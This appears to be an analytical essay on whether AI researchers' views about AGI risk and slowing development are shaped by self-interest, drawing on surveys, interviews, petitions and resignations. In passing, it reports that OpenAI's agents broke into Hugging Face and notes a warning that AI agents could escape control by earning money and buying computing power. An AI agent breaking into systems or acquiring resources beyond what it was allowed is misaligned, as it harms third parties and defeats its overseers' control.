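|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
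| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, as the prediction about pay implies. But they also disagreed most with the idea that safety work wastes time, which is unexpected from people who profit from speed. Neither difference means much. The averages in the table are consistent with an industry group of only 14 people, and if four of them had each answered one step lower, the gap over whether risks are overstated would have almost vanished.

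The large gap is between safety researchers and everyone else, and it fits self-interest quite well, since safety researchers' careers depend on AI being dangerous. But most people in AI safety were presumably worried about AI before they had a career there to protect. The safety researchers' averages also come from only seven people, most of whom Field recruited through a single fellowship program. They may have held similar opinions because they had read the same things and talked to each other.

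Field instead favors the explanation that many experts are unworried because they don't know the research on AI safety. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer (0.23 squared).

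The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field tried to test the effect of information directly by giving each respondent one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. None had a clear effect on opinions. This is only weak evidence against ignorance being the main reason people don't worry, because one short passage may not be enough to change someone's mind. Also, only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

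AI Impacts has data on a related question, how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, but two of the published tables contradict each other. In one, people who had thought little about these impacts gave a median chance of 10% to an extremely good outcome. In the other, 68% of what seems to be the same group gave a chance above 10%, but no more than half of a group can be above its median. Neither table is usable until someone checks it against the raw answers. On the separate questions about extinction, the median was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the impacts and 5% among those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think more about AI because they are worried about it.

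### Interviews at labs and universities

The best evidence about frontier labs comes from interviews that Field and colleagues conducted in 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. They found seven through papers the researchers had written on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight through contributions to conference workshops on related topics, and ten through personal connections and other participants' recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics (five of them doctoral students), and five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

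Most of those at frontier labs saw a clear path to automating AI research by incrementally improving existing methods. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of a field, but a professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

Participants largely attributed this divide to incentives. A lab researcher said that in a university "you can't talk about this, or we'll, lose funding or something". A doctoral student said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving its own successors) risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some skeptics said that labs answer to investors and benefit from exaggerating what their systems can do.

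The lab researcher and the skeptics who mentioned investors were describing the other side's motives. The doctoral student's explanation deserves more weight because it reflects badly on the student's own profession. The same is true of a professor's remark that skepticism is a cultural habit in academia, where people who don't criticize seem not to know enough.

If academics do keep quiet about AGI to protect their grants, they are acting out of self-interest, but they fear their colleagues' ridicule rather than losing their jobs to machines, as Turing suspected. They would face that ridicule even if AGI turned out to be impossible. The two fears also need different remedies, because the ridicule should fade as more colleagues take AGI seriously, whereas the threat to their jobs would grow.

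The possibility of people losing their relevance or employment comes up in six of the 25 transcripts. A professor in China predicted that once AI improves itself, "the companies don't need so many researchers" and "You become irrelevant." By comparison, 18 contain the concern that automated research would make every other AI risk worse, and 17 contain the fear that it would outpace people's ability to understand or control AI.

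Six is a low number, given that the interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, were about machines doing the participants' own work, and included a direct question about what risks they saw. Perhaps most participants were not very worried about their jobs, or perhaps they were embarrassed to mention them just after discussing risks to humanity, though Field and colleagues had promised anonymity. The professor's remark was about researchers at companies, so even this example may not express a personal fear.

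The sample is small and not random, and one person devised the categories of concern. To compare participants by employer, Field and colleagues had Claude sort the transcripts, and Claude is made by one of the labs they were studying. Participants' accounts of other people's opinions also call for caution. Those who knew Chinese AI researchers described widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion, but respondents to the AI Impacts survey who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than anyone else. Both could be right, since Asia is much larger than China and an intelligence explosion is a bolder prediction than HLMI. A few people's impressions of a whole research culture may also have been wrong.

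### Selection, information and culture

Lab researchers and academics would disagree about AGI even if self-interest had no effect on their opinions, because people choose where to work. Participants in the interviews said that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier labs. Suppose that 1,000 people finish doctorates in machine learning and half of them believe AGI is near. If 300 of the 500 believers and 100 of the 500 doubters join labs, believers make up three quarters of the new lab staff but only a third of those who went elsewhere. Their choice of employer alone creates this gap of 42 percentage points.

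Now suppose that the labs raise their pay enough to attract 300 of the doubters too. Believers then make up half of the lab staff and half of the people elsewhere, so the stronger financial incentive has eliminated the gap. The size of the gap therefore does not show how much money influences opinion. Money could still influence researchers' views even though forecasts from industry and academia were nearly identical in the AI Impacts survey.

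Lab researchers also know things that academics don't. One participant who had left a frontier lab thought the main difference was "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", including having seen that earlier arguments for expecting a slowdown were wrong. Events since the interviews have mostly supported the lab researchers' views. Within about a year, agents at OpenAI were completing hours of research unaided, and AI had solved famous problems in mathematics. This makes better information a more plausible explanation for their confidence, although financial interest could have influenced them even if they were right.

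O'Donovan and colleagues expected closeness to the technology to have the opposite effect. They cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed, because they see its problems. They think their survey supports this, since the views of the researchers who responded were more varied and uncertain than the public debate about AI. In the interviews, however, the people closest to the most capable systems were the most confident about where those systems were going. MacKenzie's idea may apply better to a finished product, whose faults insiders know, than to one that keeps improving faster than outsiders expect.

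Colleagues influence opinions too. A lab researcher said that the company's leaders raised worries about self-improving AI themselves and encouraged staff to discuss them. Someone who spends years in such a company will probably take the subject more seriously than someone whose colleagues laugh at it, even if both earn the same. But moving from a university to a lab changes a researcher's pay, information and colleagues together, so comparing people at the two kinds of institution can't separate these causes, even with a large sample.

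Interests may affect what people say more than what they believe. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and announced in September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, public statements from the labs understate how worried their staff are, and an anonymous survey would find more concern. This is one person's account, but it is a reason to trust anonymous answers more than press interviews.

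### Studies that could isolate self-interest

Surveys would be more informative if they followed the same people over time. AI Impacts invites recent authors to each round, so results can change because different people respond as well as because people change their minds. This also applies to its 2024 results, announced as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and summarized as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions a consistent panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that this makes it possible to track how individuals change their minds.

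With such a panel, one could compare people who move from a university to a lab with people who stay. Suppose that the movers' median estimate of the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 6%, while the stayers' falls from 10% to 9%. The movers' estimate would probably have fallen by one point anyway, so the move accounts for the other three. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis. The institute's panel would be too small for it, since its 2025 wave included only 120 computer scientists and people from industry. If a tenth of them changed jobs in a year, only about a dozen people could be studied.

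Tracking the same people as they change jobs removes the differences that existed before they moved, but it doesn't separate the effect of money from the effects of information and colleagues. A change of opinion can also cause a change of job. When he resigned, Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so his opinion of them at that point is weak evidence of how leaving affects a person's views.

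A sudden change in share value would be a better test, because it changes how much researchers stand to gain without changing what they know or whom they work with. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 was such a change, at least for staff who did not expect the price. Someone could have surveyed its researchers before and after the listing on how fast they wanted AI to progress, and compared those with large and small holdings. If financial interest affects opinion, those who gained most should have shifted most toward wanting faster progress.

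Early employees own more shares than recent ones and may have joined for different reasons, so the most reliable comparison would be between people hired at nearly the same time. Two engineers who joined a few months apart, one before and one after a jump in the company's valuation, could have the same job and the same opinions but very different stakes. The study of star scientists' deaths similarly used events unrelated to the merits of anyone's ideas.

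Even this test would be imperfect. A researcher who becomes rich has more to gain from further rises in the share price, which should make her more in favour of moving fast. But she also needs her salary less, so she is freer to say what she thinks or to leave. These effects could cancel out. Comparing staff who have to keep most of their shares with staff who can sell could partly separate them, since those who can sell no longer depend on the company's future. But the companies would have to share their records of who owns what, and they have no obvious reason to do so.

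Experiments would be easier to run and would test the fear of losing one's job more directly. A survey could show half its respondents evidence that AI will soon do most AI research, and the other half equally strong evidence that it will soon do most of the work of surgeons. Both groups would learn that AI is progressing quickly, but only the first would learn that its own jobs are at risk. If the first group was more likely to want slower progress, self-interest would be a likely cause, although that group might also fear that AI that improves itself is more dangerous than AI that performs surgery.

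Such an experiment would need about 550 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect, if the evidence about their own jobs moved people by 0.2 points on a five-point scale and answers varied as much as they did in Field's survey. AI Impacts could run one this large, since more than 1,300 people answered some of its questions in 2023.

Respondents may also be unwilling to admit a selfish motive. Survey researchers can get around this with a list experiment. They give half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same four plus a fifth, such as "I would like AI progress to slow down so that I can keep my job." If the average is 1.8 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, about 30% of respondents agree with the fifth statement, and no individual has had to admit it. The question would take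 a minute to answer, but nobody seems to have asked AI researchers.

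## What researchers have done to slow AI

When a researcher criticizes her employer, resigns or risks her shares, she gives better evidence that she wants slower progress than a survey respondent does, because she has something to lose. Her act is also better evidence of her motive. Someone who only wanted to protect her career might well sign a petition for rules that bind every lab, but she would be unlikely to give up much money to slow down one lab, since a single departure barely delays AGI.

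### The 2023 call for a six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reports that Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the request did not cover all AI research or systems already on the market.

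The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reports that more than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, while other counts exceed 50,000. No lab paused. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom".

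Most academics gave up nothing by signing the call for a pause, because only a few companies were training models large enough to be affected. A pause might even have helped professors by holding back their better-equipped competitors. Either self-interest or concern for others could therefore explain why they signed, so we can't infer their motives from their signatures alone.

Within weeks, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked signatories for those reasons. They report in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that they emailed 143 early signatories, mostly people with public addresses and people connected to their university. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the signatories.

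Almost none of the early signers signed the letter in the hope of getting a pause. They wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Counting signatures as votes for a pause therefore overstates support for one, at least among the early signers.

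Most interviewees brought up job losses, but nearly always other people's. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics and AI in South Africa, feared that mass unemployment would lead to violence. Only two described a threat to themselves. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student who writes and does mathematics, said "I feel vaguely threatened". Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said that for the first time he felt a tangible risk to jobs despite his technical expertise. He also writes a newsletter about AI and jobs, so he had a professional reason to raise the subject.

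Nobody complained that AI would take away credit for discoveries. Credit came up only as a reason for developers to hurry, when Perilli said people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would not let ethicists stop them.

Some of the proposals suited academics. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), wanted strong rules for industry that "should not inhibit research". Phillip Isola, a professor at MIT, would have been more comfortable if AI development happened only in research. But Isola also mentioned regulating advanced AI like nuclear and biological weapons, which would restrict professors too. The interviewees may have been embarrassed to admit selfish motives, and people who agree to a half-hour interview about a letter probably have stronger public-spirited reasons than those who don't.

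### Lab staff and later statements

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed, as did Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

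The statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute, but very few came from people building the technology. The table compares the institute's count of lab staff who signed, from its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), with first-day signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition calling for the means to slow automated AI development.

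| Employer | Ban on superintelligence, 2025 | Means to slow AI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google (only DeepMind in 2025) | 5 | 191 |
| Meta | 0 | 62 |

The petition was much easier for lab staff to sign because it asked no company to slow down and had their bosses' approval. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the petition and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. None of the three labs' leaders had signed the 2025 statement.

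Opinion may have changed too. A week before the petition appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Because the request, the employers' attitude and the news all changed, the table can't show how much each mattered.

Even with this approval, 267 of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous, so some may have thought that signing could still hurt them. The named signers included a recruiter and an account executive, so not all the signers were researchers.

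Someone could sign this petition out of fear for their job or fear for humanity, but the signers' comments that Axios quotes are about catastrophe. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center also faults Anthropic for dropping its promises to pause unilaterally and for lobbying to weaken safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN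 #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

This statement includes no call to slow AI development, and some of its signers want to speed it up. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, signed alongside the founders of three campaign groups that want AI paused. Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey, also signed.

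Several signers could gain if Anthropic's reputation suffers. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Self-interest could explain why they signed, but that would not make their charges false. It is a poor explanation for the three Fields Medalists who signed, since they don't compete with Anthropic.

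### Criticizing an employer

Employees who criticize their own company risk more than outsiders do. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI labs signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They accepted that AI could bring unprecedented benefits but warned that it could also cause human extinction. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation, but did not ask for slower development. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

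In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him about the danger of AI and put the chance that it could kill everyone within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Someone seeking advancement would not normally say this about their employer's central problem. The statement was less risky at a company whose leaders often warn of catastrophe, however, and alignment researchers benefit when others take the problem seriously.

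A few weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers and the company disagree about why. By October 1, OpenAI had said that they mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company later added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

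The researchers reject this. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. He was the technical contact for that investigation and said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say that conduct considered normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal.

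Neither side's account of the dismissals describes an attempt to slow AGI. Wang coined the term "pacing" and signed the July petition, but OpenAI had helped word it, and neither side gives it as the reason for the dismissals. In their letter, the researchers defend cooperation with outside evaluators and call OpenAI "much more than a job".

Their earlier conduct isn't clear evidence of self-sacrifice either, because they say they thought they were following the rules. Publishing the letter could serve both motives, since it defends their reputations as well as the safety work. The dismissals may matter more for their effect on other people. If colleagues believe the researchers' account, they will expect harsher consequences for speaking out, and outsiders will hear fewer complaints even if just as many people are worried.

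### Leaving

Hinton was 75 when he left Google in May 2023. He told *The New York Times* that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI and that part of him now regretted his life's work. He also said he no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away.

He gave up less than a younger researcher would have. He was already famous, and he said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he might have retired soon anyway. Concern for others explains why he used his retirement to warn people, while a wish to protect his job can't, since he was giving it up.

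Hinton's case also shows that researchers who don't sign a letter may still be worried about AI. He did not sign the March letter, partly because he didn't want to criticize Google while he worked there. He also told CNN that if Americans stopped, people in China would not. He later signed the 2025 call for a ban.

Some later departures had less to do with slowing AI. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, writing that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises. He planned to study poetry, which is not what one would expect of someone motivated by money or trying to delay AGI.

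Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a much clearer protest against the pace of AI development. Public Citizen, a consumer group, says Coxon left the AI industry altogether. Coxon had signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier, then went further than it asked. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Coxon argued that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first".

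Technology companies usually give employees their shares gradually, and those who leave lose the shares they haven't yet received. Coxon left ten weeks before Anthropic's record listing, so leaving may have cost a lot of money. A researcher trying to preserve a career in AI would be unlikely to leave the field. Resigning publicly can bring attention and job offers from safety groups, but these are uncertain and probably worth much less than a frontier lab's pay.

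These cases can't show how common such worries are, because people who leave for ordinary reasons seldom tell journalists, and some who leave out of worry say nothing.

### Risking shares for the right to speak

Daniel Kokotajlo took the best-documented financial risk. He left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and he refused, even though he stood to lose shares he had already earned. The shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth.

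After press reports about these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares, and he kept his. He could not count on that when he refused to sign, so the risk he took is still good evidence of what he was willing to give up. He had already left the company, and by signing he would have lost only the freedom to criticize it.

Preserving his job can't explain this, and a wish to survive seems too weak a motive to explain it either. Kokotajlo had reason to fear for his own life, since he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity or do it catastrophic harm at about 70%. But suppose someone values their own survival at $10 million, and their freedom to criticize a lab lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only their own survival, that freedom is worth $10 to them. If they valued their family's survival ten times as highly, it would be worth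 about $110 in all, far less than $1.7 million.

Concern for a much larger number of people better explains Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, as does a dislike of being silenced, which need not have anything to do with AI. His pessimism also made the risk a little easier to take, since money is worth less to someone who doubts there will be time to spend it. He later founded the AI Futures Project, where his reputation for candor is useful, but refusing to sign for that reason would have been a very large gamble.

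### Lab leaders' calls to slow down

By the summer of 2026, lab leaders were also asking for limits. Axios reports that in June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a worldwide mechanism to pause AI. In July, Altman spoke of "the need to pace it as the models get more capable".

The calls grew stronger in September. Jakub Pachocki wrote that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that people could lose control of AI agents that earn money and buy their own computing power.

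Competition law makes it hard for companies to slow down together. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then get less for their money. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that the plaintiffs treat the company leaders' public support for slowing AI as an illegal agreement. US courts usually require evidence of an actual agreement, and executives can say similar things without having made one. But the suit gives labs another reason to ask for a government rule instead of agreeing among themselves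 to slow down. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The government did not want a slowdown either. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because China wouldn't, and if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". This is a good objection to a pause by the US alone, but *Pacing the Frontier* asks for an international effort. The labs give much the same reason for not stopping alone, but they also fear American competitors. Bessent assumes that China would refuse any deal, whereas some of the experts Nolan cites want to try one with verification, modeled on nuclear arms control.

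Whether a slowdown would mainly help the leading lab, as some critics suspect, depends on the rules. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of its closest rival. If everyone stops training for a year, the leader keeps its advantage and sells the best model for a year longer. If governments instead limit how capable a model may be, the rival reaches the limit six months after the leader, and the advantage disappears. A lab that wants a slowdown for profit should therefore support a general halt and oppose a limit. The petition does not specify which of the two should be adopted.

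Anthropic's position on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, gives the critics some support. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a July letter supporting such models, and that Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which is training a model on a better model's answers. A crackdown would hinder labs trying to catch up, although Amodei's stated concerns are cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the much smaller lab Thinking Machines, also signed the petition, which is evidence against the critics' suspicion.

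A company's lobbying is more informative than its leaders' statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called in his essay for outside auditors to enforce safety rules. OpenAI might prefer one national rule to several state ones, and Pachocki doesn't control its lobbyists. Still, a company that wants binding rules should be able to name one it has supported despite some disadvantage to itself.

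OpenAI presumably lost money when it paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. But it also had to find out what had gone wrong and reassure the authorities, so the pause is what one would expect from either self-interest or concern for others. The same is true of the leaders' calls for a slowdown that binds everyone.

### Researchers who oppose slowing down

Many prominent researchers have argued publicly against slowing down. In April 2023 Andrew Ng called the proposed six-month pause a "terrible idea". He expected better models to help people in education and healthcare. He also thought that only governments could enforce a pause, and that having them halt a technology they didn't understand would set a bad precedent. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, favored regulating products but not research, and asked why anyone would want to slow the progress of knowledge.

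Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton objected that the letter exaggerated speculative dangers and distracted from harms that existing AI was causing. Someone who holds this view can want strict regulation and still see no point in delaying AGI.

Self-interest could explain why Ng and LeCun opposed a pause, since Ng has founded several AI businesses and LeCun worked for a company competing to develop AI. But LeCun also thought that language models were a poor route to human-level intelligence, so a pause to keep them from becoming dangerous would have seemed pointless to him. Kapoor and Narayanan less obviously had something to gain, and one might have expected professors who dislike big companies to welcome a pause that restricted only those companies.

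Far more researchers have kept working. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,324 signatures by early August. Even at Anthropic, whose employees supplied the most on the first day, the 533 signers were only about a tenth of the 5,300 people the company employed by November. Many of the others may be content with the current speed, doubt that petitions work, or have never seen this one.

Most of the signers also stayed in their jobs, as one would expect whichever motive they had.
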